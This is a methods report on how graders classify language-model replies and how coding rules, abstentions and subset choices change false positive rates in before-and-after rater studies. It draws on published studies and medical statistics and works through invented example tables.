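The first two columns follow examples printed in the instructions, and the others apply the written rules, so a language model might not always grade this way. Wei and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues each put two of the five replies in the incorrect group, but not the same two, so you could not infer one group's false positive rate from the other's.

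The fourth reply fits two of Zhang and colleagues' definitions, so its grade is unclear. It says that the model doesn't know, which makes it not attempted, but it also adds a false claim, which makes it incorrect. The instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) count only explicit refusals as refusals, and they count any "X or Y" reply as incorrect unless both candidates are right.

The keyword rule makes the strangest mistakes. If someone answered a question about a monument with "the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier", the rule would count the answer as an abstention. It would also change the third reply in the table from incorrect to not attempted if a comma replaced the reply's first full stop.

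Moon also codes a reasoning model's reply as an abstention if it reaches the length limit before the reasoning ends. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll probably counted unfinished replies as incorrect in their replication. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* counts a reply as not attempted if the grader doesn't return a usable grade, which makes the model appear to abstain more often than it did.

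### Disputed replies in SimpleQA Verified

A grader can give the same reply different grades even when the instructions stay the same. Haas and colleagues collected replies from several models and had a language model grade each one ten times under SimpleQA's original instructions, with the grader's randomness turned up. They then read the replies whose grades varied most and found four recurring problems.

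| Dispute | Question and key | What the reply said |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Who governed Assam from February to May 1949? Sri Prakasa | The right name, with extra dates |
| Is it correct? | How many stars could Annie Jump Cannon classify per hour by 1913? 200 | Three a minute, or 180 an hour |
| Is it an attempt? | What is the full name of Juan Guzmán, a footballer born in 1988? Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo | It could find no such player, and asked for more details |
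| Is it an attempt? | How many years did Burt work in his department in the show *Severance*? 7 | The show doesn't give an exact number |

This method finds hard cases but can't show how common they are, because the extra randomness makes grades vary more than they would in normal use.

Haas and colleagues then changed the instructions and added a range of acceptable answers to the key for numerical questions. Small counts must match exactly, medium-sized numbers can be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%. For example, the key for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. The old grader marked 8,333 incorrect, but the new one accepts it. The ranges can also be stricter than the old instructions, which allowed both 115,000 and 124,000 citations when the key was 120,000. The new range is 118,000 to 122,000.

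Adding the ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. A change in grading can therefore look like a small improvement in the model.

The new instructions also tell the grader to judge only the part of a reply that answers the question, which should settle cases like the one about the governor of Assam. To address disputes over whether a reply counts as an attempt, they add more examples of replies that avoid answering and classify a list with no final choice as not attempted. How such lists are classified can change the false positive rate in a rater study, as the earlier example with ten of them showed.

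The *Severance* reply would probably now count as not attempted, which suits a benchmark better than a rater study. The reply gives no number, but it claims that the show never states one, which is false if the answer key is right. Excluding the reply would hide whether a rater caught this error.

Haas and colleagues don't report how often the new grader agrees with people.

### Agreement with human graders

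Published agreement figures are mostly high. Wei and colleagues read 300 SimpleQA replies, 100 from each of the three grades, and disagreed with the grader on two. They say they did no formal study of the grader, and most of the replies may have been easy to classify.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports a more careful check, in which two people labelled 400 short answers without seeing the automatic grades. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.95 between the two people, and 0.97 and 0.93 between the automatic grader and each person. Agreement between the people fell to 0.85 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. A better grader won't resolve cases where people disagree about what the answer key allows.

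Agreement is lower in some other settings, and graders often count too many abstentions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a person and a language model agreed on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the language model labelled the reply an abstention. The paper calls this bias acceptable because it doesn't favour any particular model, but all 100 replies came from GPT-4o-mini, so this check can't show whether the bias varies between models. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, found the same tendency. Its grader disagreed with the majority of three people four times, each time by labelling something an abstention when they had not. The three people were unanimous on 91.5% of the 200 labels.

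In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of answers to legal questions, the grader was too strict. It agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and in most of the disagreements it marked an answer incorrect that people accepted. Some of these answers were true but not specific enough.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

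People accepted 28% of the answers in the grader's "incorrect" group (10.8 out of 37.9). In a rater study, raters would often approve these answers with good reason. Suppose they approve 80% of the answers that people accept and 40% of the rest, which are invented rates. The false positive rate on the grader's "incorrect" group would be:

(10.8 × 80% + 27.1 × 40%) / 37.9 = 51%

The true rate is 40%. SimpleQA's grader made a similar mistake in the 1,000-question check of the answer key. It marked 56 of the person's answers incorrect, but Wei and colleagues found that 15 of them were correct. Those 15 were under 2% of the correct answers but 27% of the answers marked incorrect. The more accurate the answers are, the more a few such mistakes can distort the false positive rate.

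### How the grader can change a finding

Moon's study gives the most detailed comparison of graders. It covers four families of small open models, each at three stages of training. The main grader, a Qwen3 model, used Kalai and colleagues' version of the SimpleQA instructions. A second language model, gpt-oss-20b, graded 3,297 of the same replies. The two graders agreed 97.5% of the time on whether a reply was an abstention. When both classed a reply as an attempt, they agreed 98.2% of the time on whether it was correct.

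Two language models with the same instructions could make the same mistakes, so Moon also labelled 300 replies by hand, 240 chosen at random and 60 on which the main grader and the keyword rule had disagreed. Moon did not know which model had written each reply or how the graders had marked it. A Claude model separately labelled the same replies, and Moon settled the eight cases where their labels differed.

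| Agreement with the final labels | 240 random replies | 60 disputed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Main grader | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Keyword rule | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The keyword rule did badly partly because many models abstain without stating it. When the prompt set a 75% confidence threshold, the main grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those had no statement of abstention in the first sentence. For the released version of the model Tulu 3, the main grader counted 5.2% of replies as abstentions and the keyword rule counted 0.2%.

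This difference reversed one of Moon's findings. Moon compared how often models answered when their stated confidence was above the threshold in the prompt and when it was below. With the main grader, models answered 6.2 percentage points more often above the threshold, as one would hope, but with the keyword rule they answered 3.2 points less often above it.

Agreement also varied with training. For OLMo 3, another of the models, the two language models grading its answers agreed on correctness for 98.3% of attempts before preference training, 99.0% after it and 92.2% in the released version, which had further training. Some of that drop may be chance, since each version gave only about 275 replies, including abstentions, but the share of replies cut off by the length limit also rose, from 1.2% to 5.5% and then 11.2%. Training that changes a model's style can also change how often the grader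 makes mistakes.

### A rise caused by grading errors alone

Suppose a study excludes abstentions, but the grader mislabels 20% of them as incorrect answers. The counts below come from the invented confident-completion example, in which the model starts guessing. Raters approve 40% of wrong answers and no abstentions, both before and after that change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
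| Wrong answers | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 8 | 16 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 10 |
| Abstentions mislabelled as incorrect | 6 | 2 |
| True false positive rate | 8/20 = 40% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Measured false positive rate | 8/26 = 30.8% | 16/42 = 38.1% |
| Replies graded correctly | 94% | 98% |

The false positive rate appears to rise by 7.3 points, although neither the raters nor the grader has changed. This is a mix effect, as in the previous section, because mislabelled abstentions make up 23% of the "incorrect" group before training and 5% after. Excluding abstentions was supposed to prevent this, but the grader labelled some of them "incorrect", so they were still counted. The grader's overall agreement with the true labels, 94% before training and 98% after, would probably reassure readers of a paper despite this problem.

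The measured rate can also fall. Suppose the model still abstains 30 times after training and gives the same 20 wrong answers, but half of its abstentions are now phrased like the *Severance* reply. If the grader recognised every abstention before training but marks these 15 incorrect, the false positive rate falls from 8/20, or 40%, to 8/35, or 23%. Raters would seem much better at catching errors even though only the wording of the abstentions had changed.

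When graders label too many answers as abstentions, the wrong answers they remove are likely to be hedged ones. If raters catch hedged errors more often than plain ones, as in the earlier invented study of hedges, removing them raises the false positive rate.

### Safeguards

Graders should not know which model wrote a reply, because someone who expects the trained model to be deceptive may judge its ambiguous answers more harshly. Blinding is imperfect, since graders may recognise a model's style, but it takes little effort. If the grader is a language model, researchers should also check whether it favours its own replies. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its grader and found that the grader agreed with one of the human labellers almost as closely on its own answers (a kappa of 0.97) as on GPT-4o's (0.98).

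Graders should not know what the raters said either. A grader who sees that a rater approved a borderline answer may be more inclined to call it correct, which would turn a false positive into a correct approval. In the invented table at the start of the report, raters approved 20 of 50 incorrect answers. If seeing those approvals led the grader to mark three of the 20 as correct, the false positive rate would fall from 40% to 36% (17/47).

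Two people should grade the borderline replies separately, and a third can settle their disagreements. Researchers can find these replies by grading everything several times, as Haas and colleagues did, or by comparing two different graders. They also need a random sample of the rest, because neither method will flag a reply that every grader gets wrong in the same way. They should report agreement separately for the two samples, since Moon's main grader did about ten points worse on disputed replies than on random ones.

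Researchers should report agreement for each category and each model. In the mislabelling example, someone who checked only the replies marked as abstentions would find no mistakes, because every mistake is in the "incorrect" group. That group is the denominator of the false positive rate, so it should have the largest sample. Wei and colleagues set a good example by reading 100 replies from each grade, but a before-and-after study would need to do this for both versions of the model. The difference between 23% and 5% mislabelled would have a standard error of about 10 points with 20 replies in each sample, and under 5 points with 100.

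This kind of check can also be used to correct the result. If it shows that 6 of the 26 "incorrect" replies are abstentions that raters rejected, removing them gives 8/20, the true rate of 40%. Moon similarly adjusted each model's score by the average difference between the hand labels and the main grader's labels on 20 of its replies. Every model still scored worse than one that always abstained, which was the study's first prediction.

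Moon recalculated the scores, counting all cut-off replies first as abstentions and then as wrong answers. That prediction held both times. OLMo 3's released version scored −0.14 under the first rule and −0.48 under the second, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. Researchers could likewise report a false positive rate under both rules.

Checks often also reveal a gap in the instructions. In *AgentAbstain*, the grader at first failed to recognise partial abstentions, in which an agent refuses the harmful step of a task but completes the safe ones, so the researchers added them to its instructions. Researchers who make such a change partway through a rater study should regrade the replies from both versions of the model with the final instructions.

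## Which analysis makes a before-and-after comparison fair?

Even with perfect grading, a before-and-after comparison can mislead if the two false positive rates cover different questions or different kinds of reply. Wen and colleagues kept the questions the same by using only those the model got wrong both times (the both-wrong subset). Their models almost always gave an answer, but if a model can abstain, the result depends on whether "incorrect" includes abstentions.

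Suppose it does, and 40 questions count as incorrect both times. In these invented counts, raters approve 40% of wrong answers and no abstentions.

| Change in the reply | Questions | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to wrong answer | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Abstention to wrong answer | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Abstention to abstention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 6 (15%) | 14 (35%) |

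The false positive rate rises from 15% to 35% because of a mix effect, which remains even when the questions are kept the same. On the 15 questions with wrong committed answers both times, the rate stays at 40%.

Researchers could instead drop the abstentions and compare all the wrong answers, 15 before and 35 after. The approval rate is also 40% both times, but only because raters approve the new wrong answers as often as the old ones. The model may have been abstaining on hard questions, where errors are also harder to spot. If raters approved 12 of the 20 new wrong answers instead of 8, the rate over all wrong answers would rise from 40% to 51% (18/35), while the rate on the 15 questions would still be 40%.

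### Selection by outcome

Comparing different sets of questions has produced a misleading result. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested a model on 8,139 questions about social situations. The text accompanying each question did not settle the answer, so the correct option was "unknown". The other two options were an answer that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Safety training made the model choose "unknown" much more often. The table shows how many of its other answers fitted the stereotype. The second row is calculated from Han's counts of how each answer changed.

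| | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|
| All questions the model answered | 1,397 of 1,620 (86.2%) | 535 of 575 (93.0%) |
| The 564 questions it answered both times | 527 (93.4%) | 524 (92.9%) |

In the first row, the model's answers look more stereotyped after safety training, but the second row shows almost no change. Training turned 59% of the stereotyped answers and 75% of the others into abstentions, so stereotyped answers made up a larger share of those that remained. Han therefore doesn't treat the rise in the first row as evidence about the model's preferences.

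Medical statisticians call a similar problem "truncation by death". *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* describes a trial that measures patients' quality of life after a year, which can't be measured for those who have died. If the treatment keeps frail patients alive, average quality of life could be lower among treated survivors than among untreated survivors, even though the treatment harmed nobody. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that comparing survivors then means comparing two different populations.

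Principal stratification avoids this by grouping patients according to what would happen to them under each treatment. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces the idea to James Robins, who proposed in 1986 to study only the people who would survive either way. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin later made it a general method. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) sets out the four groups. In a rater study, training corresponds to the treatment and the model committing to a wrong answer corresponds to survival, because raters can only approve an error if the model makes one.

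| Wrong answer before | Wrong answer after | Medical equivalent | Questions among the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Survives either way | 15 |
| No | Yes | Survives only with treatment | 20 |
| Yes | No | Survives only without treatment | 0 |
| No | No | Dies either way | 5 |

The effect of interest is the average change within the first group. *Causal Inference* (2017) writes it as:

effect = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *W*(1) = *W*(0) = 1]

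For a rater study, *Y* is 1 if the rater approves the answer and 0 otherwise, and *W* is 1 if the reply is a wrong committed answer. *Y*(1) and *W*(1) are the values after training, and *Y*(0) and *W*(0) are the values before it. In the invented example, the effect is 6/15 − 6/15, or zero. The comparison is fair because treatment can't move anyone from one group to another. *Hard, harder, hardest* compares the groups to characteristics that people have before a trial starts.

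Medical researchers can rarely tell who belongs to which group, because they see each patient under only one treatment. In *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objects to studying the effect of an HIV vaccine on people who would be infected with or without it, because "you have no idea who those individuals are." Another panellist, Devan Mehrotra, defends the method, which his team had chosen in advance for the main analysis of a major trial.

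The objection is much weaker in a rater study, because researchers can ask both models every question and see which group each question belongs to. If a model's replies vary from run to run, a question's group depends partly on chance, but both rates still cover the same questions.

### What the fair subset leaves out

The fair subset can be very small. With 15 questions and different raters before and after, chance could easily produce a change of up to about 35 percentage points. With 100 questions, roughly the number in each of Wen and colleagues' both-wrong subsets, the figure is about 14 points, less than any of the increases they found. Each rater judges many answers, which adds uncertainty that these estimates leave out.

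Researchers can enlarge the subset cheaply by running both models on many questions before paying any raters. If both models get the same 15% of questions wrong, researchers need about 670 questions to find 100 for the subset. They should still show raters plenty of correct answers, since people who see only wrong ones may learn to reject everything.

A larger sample would still not be typical of the model's errors, because training removes questions from the subset when the model learns to answer them correctly or skip them. In Han's data, 93.4% of the early answers on the 564 questions were stereotyped, compared with 86.2% of all the early answers. The subset also leaves out questions on which the model has started guessing, which produce 20 of the 35 wrong answers after training in the invented example. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know about all 35. *Causal inference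 with recurrent and competing events* warns that if a subset like this is small, it may be unclear how useful its results are for decisions.

When training has several stages, the questions a model gets wrong both before training and after the first stage will differ from those it gets wrong both before training and after the second. Similarly, *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) notes that the group of people who would survive under either treatment can change as a trial continues. To compare all the stages fairly, researchers would need questions the model gets wrong at every stage, and each added stage will leave fewer of them.

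### The full reporting table

No single subset suits every reader, so researchers should publish a table showing, for each model, how many answers in each category received each possible verdict. Readers can then calculate the rates they need. The table below uses invented counts for 100 questions, including the 40 above. Each cell gives the count before training, then the count after.

| Answer category | Approved | Unsure | Rejected | Total |
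|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 → 38 | 4 → 4 | 8 → 8 | 50 → 50 |
| Partly correct | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 10 → 10 |
| Wrong | 6 → 14 | 3 → 7 | 6 → 14 | 15 → 35 |
| Abstention | 0 → 0 | 5 → 1 | 20 → 4 | 25 → 5 |
| Total | 49 → 57 | 14 → 14 | 37 → 29 | 100 → 100 |

Readers can use it to calculate the false positive rate under any of the main coding rules.

| Replies that count as incorrect | "Unsure" counts as | False positive rate before | After |
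|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Not approved | 6/15 = 40% | 14/35 = 40% |
| Wrong answers | Excluded | 6/12 = 50% | 14/28 = 50% |
| Wrong answers | Approved | 9/15 = 60% | 21/35 = 60% |
| Wrong answers and abstentions | Not approved | 6/40 = 15% | 14/40 = 35% |
| Wrong and partly correct answers | Not approved | 11/25 = 44% | 19/45 = 42% |
| Everything except correct answers | Not approved | 11/50 = 22% | 19/50 = 38% |

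The same verdicts produce a rise of 20 points, a fall of about two points or no change.

The table does not link the replies to the same question, so it can't show the rate on the 15 questions the model got wrong both times. To show that, researchers need to publish a table of changes like the one at the start of this section, with the number of approvals for each kind of change. Better still, they can release a file with one row per verdict, listing the question, the model, the reply, its category and an anonymous code for the rater. Readers could then separate hedged answers from plain ones or check whether one rater accounts for much of the result.

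Publishing a complete table takes little work, but medical researchers often don't do it. Their reporting guideline, STARD, calls for a clear account of missing and inconclusive results and how researchers handled them. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a review of diagnostic studies in acute care, which found that only about a third of the studies gave such an account.

### Choosing the main rule in advance

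Researchers should choose the main coding rule before they see any verdicts, as with a pass threshold for programs, so that they can't pick whichever of the six rates looks best. They should write down what counts as an abstention and as a wrong answer, which replies enter each denominator, how they will treat "unsure", and which questions they will compare.

For a study of whether errors became harder to spot, a good main rule is to count only wrong committed answers, treat "unsure" as not approved, and include only questions that the AI answered wrongly both before and after. The other rules serve as checks. If they all show a change in the same direction, the choice of rule matters little. If not, researchers should report which kind of reply causes the disagreement. In the invented study, abstentions cause it, because every rule that counts them as incorrect produces a rise and no other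 rule does.

Han's study shows how to follow a rule set in advance, even when the result is inconvenient. Training the model on short, rewritten replies had made it answer slightly more often, and Han wanted to know whether the replies' length was the reason. Han trained one control version on long, unedited replies and another on the same replies cut to the shorter length. Before testing, Han decided to leave the question open if the result for the version trained on cut replies fell between the results for the other two. Han did so when the result fell in that range.

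Even when a rule is chosen in advance, its result can depend on an arbitrary detail. Han had also decided that the safety-trained model should abstain on at least 93% of the ambiguous questions. Across ten arrangements of the answer options, the abstention rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, and the model passed in two arrangements and failed in eight. Instead of claiming a pass, Han reported that the result depended on the format.

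### Bounds for disputed replies

Researchers also need a plan for replies the graders can't agree on. In an invented example, the graders agree that 20 answers are wrong, and raters approved eight of those. The graders can't agree whether another ten replies are wrong answers or abstentions, and raters approved five of them.

| Treatment of the ten disputed replies | False positive rate |
|---|---|
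| None counts as wrong | 8/20 = 40% |
| All count as wrong | 13/30 = 43.3% |
| Only the five that raters did not approve count as wrong | 8/25 = 32% |
| Only the five that raters approved count as wrong | 13/25 = 52% |

A researcher who tried only the first two treatments might conclude that the disputes hardly matter. But the graders could have reason to count some of the ten as wrong and not others, and the rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 52%. Adding a reply that raters approved always raises the rate, unless it is already 100%, and adding one that they did not approve lowers it, unless it is already zero. The limits are therefore:

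lowest = *a* / (*n* + *r*)

highest = (*a* + *d*) / (*n* + *d*)

Here *n* is the number of definitely wrong answers, and *a* is the number of those answers that raters approved. Of the disputed replies, *d* is the number that raters approved and *r* is the number they did not. The intention-to-diagnose rule uses the same method to find the lowest accuracy a medical test could have.

The limits matter more for a comparison, because disputes can be settled one way before training and the other way after it. Suppose that after training there are 30 definite wrong answers, 15 of them approved, and six disputed replies, three of them approved. The approval rate is 50% whether none or all of the disputed replies count as wrong, a rise of 10 or 6.7 points respectively from the figures in the table. But the limits after training are 45.5% and 54.5%, so from these counts alone, the true change could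 be anything from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 22.5.

The extreme cases are unlikely if graders do not know the raters' verdicts, because the graders' decisions would have to match those verdicts by chance. Researchers can still narrow the range by settling more disputes. Han did something similar with 148 replies that a program had failed to read. The original text showed that 42 of them had chosen an option, and 34 of those choices fitted the stereotype. One rule Han had considered would have counted all 148 as going against the stereotype.

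Researchers who recheck the grader's decisions should include cases where the rater and the grader agree, as well as those where they disagree. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that rechecking only the disagreements, a practice known as discrepant analysis, causes large biases in medical studies. Suppose raters approved eight of 20 supposedly wrong answers, and rechecking those eight shows that two were correct. Removing the two lowers the false positive rate from 40% to 33% (6/18). But if the grader made the same proportion of mistakes among the 12 answers that raters did not approve, three of those were correct too, and removing all five leaves the rate at 40% (6/15).

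### Making the model answer

Researchers can also prevent abstentions. Wen and colleagues did this with two-option questions, and Chen and colleagues did it by telling models to give a best guess. A rater study could show raters both models' best guesses, so that every question has an answer to judge.

In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) define the quantity that such a test aims to measure, which they call the counterfactual score. It is the average score a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) would get if it could not abstain. In their example, a customer tries a free image-labelling service that skips some images before deciding whether to buy a paid version that labels all of them. If the free version skips the images it would get wrong, its scores on the rest could mislead the customer.

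Researchers can treat each abstention as a missing prediction and adjust for it statistically, provided the classifier has some chance of answering every kind of input. If it always skips certain inputs, its hidden predictions on them could be arbitrarily bad, and no amount of data from other inputs would reveal this.

When a language model doesn't answer a question, researchers can prompt it again, but the new prompt may produce an answer that didn't exist before. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes outcomes that exist but weren't recorded from outcomes that don't exist. By contrast with language models, the classifiers that Choe and colleagues describe always make a prediction before it is either reported or withheld, so a withheld prediction is an outcome that exists.

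Forced guesses may also sound different from ordinary answers. Suppose the model in the invented study has to answer the questions it abstained on, 25 before training and five after. All its guesses are wrong and sound hesitant, so raters approve only 20% of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong answers approved | 6 of 15 | 14 of 35 |
| Forced wrong guesses approved | 5 of 25 | 1 of 5 |
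| False positive rate | 11/40 = 27.5% | 15/40 = 37.5% |

The rate rises by ten points even though raters treat each kind of answer the same way before and after. The answers that replaced the abstentions have created a new mix effect. Researchers can check for this by reporting results separately for questions on which the model would normally abstain. They can find those questions by running the model with "I don't know" allowed, as Chen and colleagues did.

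A forced-answer test helps show whether training changed what a model knows or how convincing its arguments are on a fixed set of questions. It is a poor guide to how many errors people will miss in ordinary use, where the model can decline to answer.

### Undetected errors per question

For ordinary use, a better measure is the number of wrong answers that raters approve, divided by the number of questions. In the invented study, it rises from 6 to 14 per 100. The denominator stays at 100 however many questions the model skips, so how abstentions are coded can't affect the rate unless raters approve some of them. This measure also makes disputed replies easier to handle. In the example with 20 wrong answers and ten disputed replies, raters missed eight errors if none of the disputed replies count as wrong and 13 if all of them do, and the true number can't fall outside that range.

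*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar measure, "generalized risk", for comparing whole systems in which a program rejects its own low-confidence predictions. Generalized risk is the number of silent failures (wrong predictions that the program accepts) divided by the number of all cases. Dividing silent failures by accepted predictions instead gives "selective risk", which a patient can use to judge how far to trust an accepted prediction. If a rater does the accepting, generalized risk is the number of undetected errors per question.

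They argue that a good overall measure should improve when the system makes fewer mistakes or catches more of them, if nothing else changes. The false positive rate can fail this test. Suppose training corrects five of the 15 wrong answers in the invented study, all of which raters had rejected. The false positive rate rises from 6/15, or 40%, to 6/10, or 60%, because the remaining errors are harder to catch on average. Undetected errors stay at 6 per 100 questions. The both-wrong comparison covers only the ten questions the model still gets wrong. Their false positive rate is 60% before and after training, which correctly shows that these errors have not become harder to catch.

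The number of undetected errors combines how often the model is wrong with how often raters miss its mistakes:

undetected errors per question = share of questions answered wrongly × false positive rate on wrong answers

For the invented study, this is 15% × 40% = 6% before training and 35% × 40% = 14% after. The whole increase comes from extra wrong answers, but someone who saw only the 6% and 14% might blame the raters. Medical trials have the same problem when researchers combine death and poor quality of life into one outcome. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) notes that the effect on such an outcome is well defined but mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on quality of life.

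A model that never answers has no undetected errors, so researchers should also report how many correct answers raters approve per 100 questions. In the invented study, that number is 38 both before and after, while undetected errors increase.

### A reporting checklist

The right rate depends on what the reader wants to know. The figures come from the invented study of 100 questions, with "unsure" counted as not approved.

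| Question | Rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model's errors become harder to catch? | False positive rate on questions with wrong answers both times | 40% | 40% |
| How often do raters approve this model's wrong answers? | False positive rate on all its wrong answers | 40% | 40% |
| How many errors get past raters? | Undetected errors per 100 questions | 6 | 14 |
| How likely is an approved answer to be wrong? | Wrong answers as a share of approved answers | 12% | 25% |
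| Do raters turn down good answers? | Share of correct answers not approved | 24% | 24% |
| Does the model answer more often? | Attempt rate | 75% | 95% |
| Does the model know more? | Accuracy when it must give a best guess | Needs a separate test | Needs a separate test |

A report of a before-and-after study should:

- state the main coding rule and say whether the researchers chose it before seeing the verdicts
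- give the full table of answer categories and verdicts for each model
- show how replies to the same questions changed, and how many raters approved each time
- give the number of questions behind every rate, with a margin of error
- report the attempt rate and undetected errors per question next to any false positive rate
- give the lowest and highest rates that the disputed replies allow
- include the exact question that raters answered and the prompt that told the model whether it could abstain
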